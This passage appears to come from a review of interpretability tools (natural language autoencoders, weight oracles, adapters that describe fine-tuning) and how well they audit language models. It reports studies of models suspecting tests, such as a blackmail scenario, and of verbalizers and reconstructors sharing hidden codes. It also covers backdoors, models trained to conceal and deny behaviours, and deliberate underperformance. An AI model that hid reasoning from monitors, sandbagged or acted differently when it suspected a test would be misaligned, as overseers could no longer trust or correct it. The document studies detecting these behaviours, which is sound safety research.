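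In the second stage, the two halves train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the verbalizer's texts as inputs and the real activations as targets. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because its output is a series of separate word choices and gradients don't pass through them. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

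For the open models, the verbalizer writes a group of texts about the same activation, and training makes a text more likely if it leads to a lower error than the group's average. If four texts lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the last becomes more likely and the first less likely.

This reward doesn't require readable English, so two language models could develop a private code that no person would understand. To discourage this, training adds a penalty (a KL divergence) that grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the supervised stage. The summaries and this penalty keep the text readable.

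By the end of training, the NLAs had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes more training than the last. For Gemma-3-27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer may write hundreds of tokens about a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

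### Changing a rhyme by editing its explanation

The explanations became more informative during training, though not always by much. When another model classified passages using only the Opus 4.6 explanations, its accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. A model given the passages themselves would probably do well too, so these tests are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that an NLA reveals anything new.

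Interventions provide stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit. At the end of the first line, the verbalizer's text about Opus 4.6 already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

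$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Using the difference cancels any errors that the two reconstructions share. When $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

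Adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at a single token and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a word more likely. But the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

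### Looking for hidden codes

If the two halves had developed a private code, rewording the text should break it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found much the same for a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Having a model from outside the pair reword an explanation typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting an explanation of a different conversation. But one rewrite in 20 moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in the wording showed which rewrites would do this.

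These tests would miss a code that used false facts. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever a story contains a lamp, and the reconstructor learns to read "mirror" as a lamp. A paraphrase or translation would keep the mirror. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small NLAs trained on artificial stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false details. When Dingeto used a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer, the share of these coded details that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true details continued to matter. The codes were therefore specific to the verbalizer and reconstructor that had trained together. The experiment doesn't show that large NLAs use such codes, but swapping the reconstructor would be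 a better test for them than paraphrasing.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

Safety researchers want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, since it might behave differently in real use. A model may represent this suspicion internally without mentioning it in its output. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and could use the affair for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

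To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and had another model check the explanations at those tokens for signs that it recognised a test. They counted a transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 explanations showed such signs. On a sample of 186 explanations, the checking model agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time.

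The model's actual belief can't be observed, so they made three changes that should raise or lower it:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding assistant, the measure flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
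- They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose or fell as expected.
- They rewrote the prompts to look more like real requests. On all 11 evaluations they tried, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, gives rates of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for ordinary use of Claude.

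These results show that the measure moves in the right direction, but not that it is calibrated. A score of 26% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 26% of the time. There is no known true rate to compare it with, and the score depends on the number of tokens sampled. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, sampling 50 tokens would flag 39% of transcripts and sampling 100 would flag 63%. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant part of a long response.

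Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also object that although the three changes show that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, it could be a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. The steering experiment partly answers this, because its direction came from prompts that explicitly stated that the model was being tested. Still, a model can represent the idea of a test without believing that it is in one. The measure is useful for comparing evaluations, but it is weaker evidence of what the model believes.

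### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain confabulations. In the rhyme example, the explanation included a quotation about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the claims in explanations of Opus 4.6 against the original text. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, the explanation for a passage on Korean historical records included the name of a real chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises reading the explanations for themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

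The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. This is somewhat surprising, because deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so one might expect training to favour true claims. But the difference was noisy, and related false claims helped more than unrelated ones.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reported a worse trend. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B by the same method and tracked an index of confabulation and writing defects. The index rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. These correlations are less alarming than they sound, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. The index also includes bad writing, which Anthropic had also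 found getting worse. The share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points. The studies used different target models and different judges, which could explain why one found a flat rate and the other a modest rise.

The overall rate of unsupported claims is more worrying. Lek and colleagues also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that 76 to 93% of the claims they checked were either missing from the source text or contradicted by it. Yet a judge that read only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 96.6 to 99.0% of the time.

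Both results can hold because a reader seldom needs correct details to choose a continuation. One source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text is about someone's real name, which would rule out most unrelated continuations. An invented name may even help the reconstructor more than the vague phrase "a person's name", because it produces an activation closer to one that follows a real name. Training can therefore reward false details that convey the right theme.

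The error rates cover only claims about the text the model had already read. Lek and colleagues left out predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation because the source text can't show whether they are true. The excluded claims include those that matter most to someone auditing a model.

### Information that the reward misses

Lek and colleagues use a small example to show that an explanation can be informative without earning any reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, meaning (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The reconstructor has to guess a direction of length 1. With no explanation, guessing "right" gives squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 in the four cases, an average of 2. Now suppose the verbalizer correctly reports that the direction is horizontal. Guessing "right" gives an error of 0 or 4, which again averages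 2, and guessing "up" gives 2 in both cases. The explanation has ruled out half the possibilities without lowering the best achievable average error.

In general, if $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that fit the explanation $z$, the lowest achievable error is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

The reward therefore depends only on this average. Right and left average to zero, as do all four directions together.

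Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the true direction is "right", (1, 0), and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to "up", (0, 1), as to "right". At the noise level in their example, the best estimate without an explanation is about (0.48, 0.41), roughly halfway between the two. An explanation that the direction is horizontal rules out "up", and the best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0). The squared error falls from about 0.44 to less than 0.01, so the explanation now earns a reward.

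Flow-NLA repeats this over a range of noise levels. For noise $\epsilon$ and the reconstructor's estimate of it $\hat{\epsilon}$, the verbalizer's reward is

$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\|^2\,d\lambda$$

where $x_\lambda$ is the noisy activation and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise. Using many levels matters because almost clean copies give the answer away, while pure noise brings back the original problem.

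Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims in all three models and left the choice of continuation almost as accurate:

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | True continuation chosen, standard NLA | True continuation chosen, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
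| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

Lek and colleagues trained the standard NLAs in this comparison themselves. Those NLAs' explanations also had more writing defects than Flow-NLA's, but most claims were unsupported under either method. Flow-NLA mainly prevented later training from adding to the confabulations already present after the supervised stage. The four-direction example shows why a true and useful statement may receive no reward, but not why a false one should be penalised. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can still favour unsupported wording.

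A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a judge that rewarded claims the text confirmed and penalised those it contradicted. Fifty training steps with this judge, after 500 without it, made the claims substantially more accurate. When the judge was present throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by writing vague, hedged explanations. Even fifty steps with the judge made the NLA less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Lek and colleagues had chosen not to check explanations against the source text, because such checks favour what the text contains over what only the activation can reveal.

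Longer training can also make the explanations less useful. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer maths problems without written working, and checked whether the explanations mentioned a plausible method for solving them. They also tested whether the explanations revealed when a book was written. Scores on both tests improved in the first 100 steps and then fell, although the reconstruction kept improving. But finding a secret word kept getting easier for most of training. A method of calculation may help a person understand the model without helping the reconstructor much, so other content can replace it in a short text.

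This may also be why further training doesn't reliably make an NLA a better starting point for an activation oracle, although Bauer and colleagues hoped it would be one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers from different stages of training and trained them to answer questions. All did better than a plain copy of Opus 4.6, but the verbalizer from the supervised stage sometimes did better than later ones. Training a model to reproduce the preceding words often worked about as well and took less computation.

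### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong test for an explanation, however well it is measured. In their example, a text makes two claims about an activation: that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the activation, and the second describes what it does. If the first is enough to rebuild the activation, the reconstruction stays the same when the second is deleted or replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

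They make the same point with the Dallas example. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that needed only the idea of Texas would score both phrases equally. The explanation predicts that the model will answer "Sacramento" if the Texas features are swapped for California ones, so making that swap tests the explanation itself.

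In practice, the second part of an explanation usually affects the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the score depends on where the words move the vector, not on whether they are true. They apply the same reasoning to the steering experiments. Changing "reward" to "penalty" showed that the edited words picked out a direction that affected the model's choice. That evidence came from the model's behaviour, and the reconstruction score could have been just as high without that effect. This is a sound objection to using the score as a measure of faithfulness, but it doesn't show how often NLAs misdescribe what an activation does.

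Denamganaï tested a simpler version of the problem, using claims about the text. The test used the reconstructor to measure which explanation came closest to the original activation. Across 40 conversations, the verbalizer's own explanation came closer than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than versions with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47 to 73% that includes chance. The reconstructor was much more sensitive to wording than to truth. On average, changing one claim raised the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase raised it by 1.78 degrees.

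A serious weakness of the experiment is that Denamganaï had to assume the verbalizer's original explanation was true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from the released NLA for the same target model were unsupported, so many of the comparisons may have been between two false claims. The result still shows that the score barely changes when a single claim is changed, but 60.2% is a poor estimate of how well the score separates true claims from false ones.

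Dingeto's audit of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B doesn't need this assumption. It changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that reflect the activation, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But simple classifiers recovered specific facts from the activations about three times less accurately than the general subject. The activation may therefore have lacked many of the details, with the verbalizer adding plausible ones.

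Šekrst and Geld propose testing claims about an activation's role with the method used for the rhyme. Researchers would edit the claim, reconstruct the activation from both versions and steer the model with the difference. If the reconstruction didn't change, they would mark the claim as unverified. Otherwise, they could check whether the model's behaviour changed as the claim predicts. They would report claims about an activation's role separately from those that only identify the activation, and demand stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm. The steering test would sometimes reject true claims, since even the rhyme experiment worked only about half the time. The test is also hard to apply to a hidden goal, because researchers may not know what change in behaviour to expect.

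### Training the target model to be readable

Since some of the missing details are absent from the activations, training a better verbalizer can't recover them. Dingeto proposes training the target model to keep them. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers that read one layer and predict chosen facts about the input, such as which words from a list it contains. The model trains on both tasks together:

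$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

The weight $w$ controls how much the second task matters. The facts come from the data, so the verbalizer and reconstructor can't satisfy this objective by developing a shared code.

This worked almost perfectly on the artificial stories. New NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, no private codes appeared, and the target model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats. On Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, newly trained classifiers could detect the chosen content for a set of 64 words with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, up from 0.77–0.80, and loss rose by an estimated 0.010. However, a new verbalizer stated that content correctly only 44–46% of the time, compared with almost never without RECAP.

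The classifiers recover the content much more reliably than the verbalizer does, so RECAP is more useful for checking explanations than for producing them. Dingeto tested this by editing explanations to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty the false claims would otherwise have caused. A classifier on the RECAP-trained model still detected the claims with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on the ordinary model. But the method covers only facts chosen before training, whereas the main attraction of an NLA is that it can reveal things nobody thought to ask about.

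### Reading fine-tuned models

An auditor will often have an NLA for an original model but need to examine a fine-tuned version of it. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this situation with the Taboo game. They fine-tuned four open models into 12 versions, each hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and used Anthropic's released verbalizers without further training. The explanations named the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions.

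This is some of the best evidence that a verbalizer can report more than the input text. Each model's three versions received the same prompts, which contained none of the three secret words, so a verbalizer that only reconstructed the input text would have given the same answer for all three. Instead, the explanations named a version's own secret word at 12 to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

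Torrielli and colleagues also looked for ways to avoid explaining every token. Across 4.7 million explanations, a token's place in the conversation, such as whether it belonged to the user's message or the model's reply, usually predicted where useful explanations would appear better than measurements of the model's computation did. On three of their four datasets, explaining just 5% of the tokens, chosen by their place in the conversation, achieved 95.8% of the success rate of explaining them all.

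How well an NLA transfers depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) measured the FVE on a wider range of fine-tuned models. The FVE stayed about the same or rose for lightly trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models. For versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained on Taboo, it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the game, though from a higher starting point than Qwen's. The NLA no longer worked for Qwen2.5-Coder, which had a long additional round of training on code.

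They also gave the verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original's, which should isolate what the training changed. NLAs aren't trained on such differences, so they first checked whether the verbalizer could handle vector arithmetic. In analogies like king − man + woman, the explanations named the expected answer 80 to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Explanations of the differences then revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models, often at positions before the user's message began. With further training on differences, the share of explanations that named secret words outside the training set rose from 9.2 to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9 to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

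Broader changes were harder to identify. On three models trained to give bad advice about medicine, finance or sports, an auditing agent with the NLA scored an average of 2.67 out of 5. It scored 3.18 with an activation oracle and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The NLA's explanations usually opened with remarks on genre and format, such as "blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the training only in passing. The agent mistook the repeated remarks on style for the main finding.

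Explanations can also reveal things that a model fails to report when asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The text did contain the clues, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. But the verbalizer received only Qwen3-8B's activations, so they must have carried information that the model did not use when asked.

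## Explainers that read a model's weights

Activations exist only for inputs that someone has run. If a model has a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, the activations may show no sign of it on inputs without that trigger. The weights are the same for every input and contain everything the model learned in training. In the small network from the first section, inputs that leave $h_2$ switched off can't show what it does, however many are run, but anyone can read its weights. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) also points to backdoors built with cryptography, which no efficient search over inputs can trigger.

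But weights are hard to interpret, because a large model has billions of them and many different lists of weights describe the same network. For example, swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ along with their weights changes the list without changing the output.

### Weights as data

Simple statistics of a network's weights can be used to predict its accuracy. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers on four datasets, choosing the training settings at random. Each classifier had 4,970 weights in four layers. They calculated seven statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean, variance and maximum, and the same seven for its biases (constants added to each neuron's input). A standard regression method predicted the classifiers' test accuracy from these 56 numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.984 to 0.993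 ($R^2$ is like the fraction of variance explained, so 1 is perfect). Predictions from the training settings alone had an $R^2$ of only 0.918 to 0.935.

Part of the task was easy because many of the classifiers had learned almost nothing. In one large group, the largest bias in the last layer was enough to separate the good classifiers from those that performed near chance. But the predictors also ranked classifiers trained on other datasets fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.80. For larger networks with a different design, the correlations fell to between 0.28 and 0.59.

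Researchers now treat weights as data, like images or text, that other networks can learn from. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this field. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) uses networks designed to account for the swapping of neurons, and tests them by predicting the accuracy of Unterthiner and colleagues' classifiers. But predicting a network's accuracy doesn't show what the network has learned.

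### Weight oracles

Kabra and colleagues wanted answers in words. Their explainer is a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, and its targets are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting the vectors for the input tokens. They cut each weight matrix into rows of 8 or 16 numbers and turn each row $w$ into a vector that the language model can process like a word:

$$t = P\,w + e_{\text{matrix}}$$

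The learned matrix $P$ projects the row up to the dimension of the model's own token vectors, and the learned vector $e_{\text{matrix}}$ marks which matrix the row came from.

To test whether the explainer could use the weights at all, they first trained it to simulate its targets. A transformer's computation is mostly multiplying matrices by vectors. For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, −1) by the vector (1, 3) gives 4 and −1. The explainer had to identify which of ten such results was largest. Its accuracy stayed near chance for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. The matrices were always new, so it could not have memorised the answers.

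Simulating a whole MLP block was harder. The block computes

$$h_{out} = h + W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 h)$$

where GELU is a smooth version of relu. The explainer's accuracy stuck at 45%. A classifier that received only $h$, and none of the block's weights, scored 45.1%. Because the block adds to $h$ instead of replacing it, $h$ alone is often enough to guess the answer, and the explainer had learned to ignore the weights. Like text inversion, this shortcut produces correct answers from the wrong source.

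Kabra and colleagues then split the simulation into steps. The explainer did one matrix multiplication at a time, in five passes, and ordinary code did the rest. Accuracy rose to 99% on targets new to the explainer. Since a computer can multiply matrices without a language model, the result matters only as evidence that a language model can take in weights and calculate with them when code puts the steps together.

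For auditing, they trained an oracle to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether a target has dead neurons. Most of the roughly 4,400 training targets had deliberate but harmless defects, including added noise and oversized attention weights. None had a backdoor, although one defect resembled one because a certain token pushed the target towards a certain class wherever it appeared.

The test used 50 clean and 50 backdoored targets. Kabra and colleagues combined the oracle's answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score and measured its *AUROC*, which is the same as the AUC used earlier for activation oracles. If two backdoored targets score 5 and 2 and two clean ones score 3 and 1, the backdoored target scores higher in three of the four backdoored-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

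The oracle reached 0.93 on a standard backdoor, in which a trigger at the first position acts through the attention block. On a mixture of four types it reached 0.81. The table compares it with a hand-written score based on the attention weights:

| Backdoor in the mixed test | Hand-written score | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Trained to look normal to statistical detectors | 0.802 | 0.822 |
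| Trigger at the last position, mostly bypassing attention | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Trained 50 times more weakly | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The hand-written score was slightly better on the backdoor it suited best but no better than chance on two others. The oracle is therefore more useful when an auditor doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect.

It also raises many false alarms. At the setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors, it flagged 20% of clean targets. If 10 models in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 198 clean ones.

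The oracle probably recognises unusual weights without working out what they compute. When Kabra and colleagues started its training from the simulator, its AUROC rose to 0.974 on the standard backdoor but fell from 0.81 to 0.73 on the mixture. They did not train a smaller, simpler detector on the same harmless defects, so it is unclear whether the task needs a language model. Their approach would be hard to apply to a large model, whose rows would not fit in a prompt.

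### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by not putting the weights in a prompt. Its method, *Diff Interpretation Tuning* (DIT), adds a small set of weights, called an *adapter*, to a fine-tuned model to help it answer questions about how it differs from the original.

To make training pairs, they start from the answer. They pick a topic, such as Harry Potter, and have another language model answer 270 general questions with references to it. They then fine-tune a copy of the original model to answer this way only when the prompt starts with a secret trigger, "Your SEP code is" followed by three particular digits. Without the trigger, the copy learns to behave like the original. Each copy $M_i$ comes with a known answer $y_i$ to the question $q$, "What topic were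 you trained on?" A single adapter $A$ then trains on all the copies together:

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

Here $M_i \oplus A$ is copy $i$ with the adapter added. Every copy gets the same question, so the adapter can lower the loss only by making each copy's answer depend on that copy's changed weights. This rules out text inversion. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear whether the adapter works on the weights directly or on the activations they produce.

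The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others with new topics. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from a copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. In a separate test, each copy learned from 100 news stories based on one headline, which never appeared in the stories. A new adapter recovered the headlines with an average score of 4.22.

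But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the trigger's three digits, but these got none of 100 right for any of the five models. This may be because a model can reveal a behaviour by starting to perform it, but would have to run its trigger detector backwards to report the trigger. Similarly, the code of a program that checks a password can show what the password unlocks without showing the password.

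*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) extended DIT to a 70-billion-parameter model and to many kinds of behaviour, including harmful role-play and deliberate underperformance. It added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. An auditing agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it. The next-best tool reached 53%, and earlier tools that use a model's internals, such as activation oracles, reached at most 44%.

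These adapters also report behaviours that a model does not have. For AuditBench models that did not underperform on purpose, 15.8% of the answers included a claim that they did. The rate was 33.0% for two models that did underperform on purpose. Another model had learned 52 habits in order to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The adapter revealed 16 of these habits but never the goal behind them.

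### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can be surprisingly easy to detect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j - h^{\text{original}}_j\right)$$

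They used Patchscopes to turn these differences into lists of words, and also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary". With the differences added, a model trained to give risky financial advice responded with investment tips when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

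An agent that received these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent with 50 prompts but without the results did so for 39%. The test models included those from earlier sections that play Taboo or give bad advice.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes on every input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

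Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of unrelated and fine-tuning text, the agents' average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, although some of the models also learned the intended false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

Narrow test models are therefore probably easier to read than models that pick up a bad habit during ordinary, varied training. This weakens much of the evidence for activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, since many of their tests used narrow models. It may affect DIT less, because Goel and colleagues trained their copies to match the original model whenever the trigger was missing. To account for the problem, Shenoy and colleagues mixed ordinary chat into some of their training data.

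### Giving a language model the weights as text

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model with no special training for the task, could read and write small networks as plain lists of numbers, which they called *weight-space programming*. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated some of the experiments at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Without tools, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each correctly named the game a network had learned to play in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

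Most of the information came from the first layer. Each of its weights belongs to a known square of the game board, and squares where nothing ever appears keep their small starting weights, so people can see the same layout in a simple heatmap. Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three new games. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but wrongly reported that the player caught a mole by stepping on it, when the player had to use the "do nothing" action to whack it. Astra mostly failed to identify what a network does, which an auditor would need to know.

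A language model may also rely on memory to say what a network's outputs mean. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the roughly 125,000 weights of image classifiers. One had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of vehicles and animals, but Ahmed had changed the order of its outputs. Claude correctly grouped the four vehicle outputs but named them according to the usual order, so it mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses. It described a classifier of satellite images, which was 99.57% accurate, as a classifier of animal photos, and called the output for trees "frog". Most of these results come from single runs, and tracing so many weights without a calculator may be impossible in one reply. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that size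 matters even for much smaller networks. Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457.

Goworek and colleagues also tested Astra on an audit, giving it the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each, one of which wrote gibberish whenever it met a trigger. Astra could open the files but not run any code. It picked the model with the trigger in all 10 attempts when the poisoned examples had been part of training from the start, and in 7 of 10 when they came only at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 right about 17% of the time. In the easier case, Astra found that some very rare tokens had trained vectors in only one of the models. It treated these tokens as the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. Astra never identified the trigger or the behaviour in either case.

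Networks that language models write are much easier to read. Astra's network for the game Breakout used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, mostly as on-off switches. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated it into a Python program that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents write networks for tasks such as multiplication and sorting, then describe each one in at most 200 words. A new session used the descriptions to rebuild the networks, which were just as accurate as the originals. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that the descriptions helped, since an agent can work out a sorting method from the task. But the rebuilt networks were also close to the originals in size, averaging 1.74 times as many parameters, while networks built without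 the descriptions averaged 2,043 times as many.

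## Measuring the influence of training examples

*Training data attribution* estimates how a model would behave if its training data had been different. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example $i$ an importance $w_i$, which multiplies the example's loss during training. An importance of 1 leaves the example as it is, and an importance of 0 removes it. Training turns the list of importances into a model, and a measurement, such as the loss on one test question, turns the model into a number $f(w)$. The effect of removing example $i$ is

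$$\Delta_i = f(1, \dots, 1, 0, 1, \dots, 1) - f(1, \dots, 1)$$

with the 0 in position $i$. If $\Delta_i$ is positive, the test loss is higher without the example, so the example was helping.

Measuring each document's influence directly, by retraining the model without it, would take ten million training runs for a training set of ten million documents, which is small for a language model. Those runs would measure only the effect of removing single documents, not groups of them.

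### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to find observations with an unusually large effect on an estimate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The method estimates the effect of removing a training example by calculating the effect of a very small change in the example's weight in training and extrapolating from it.

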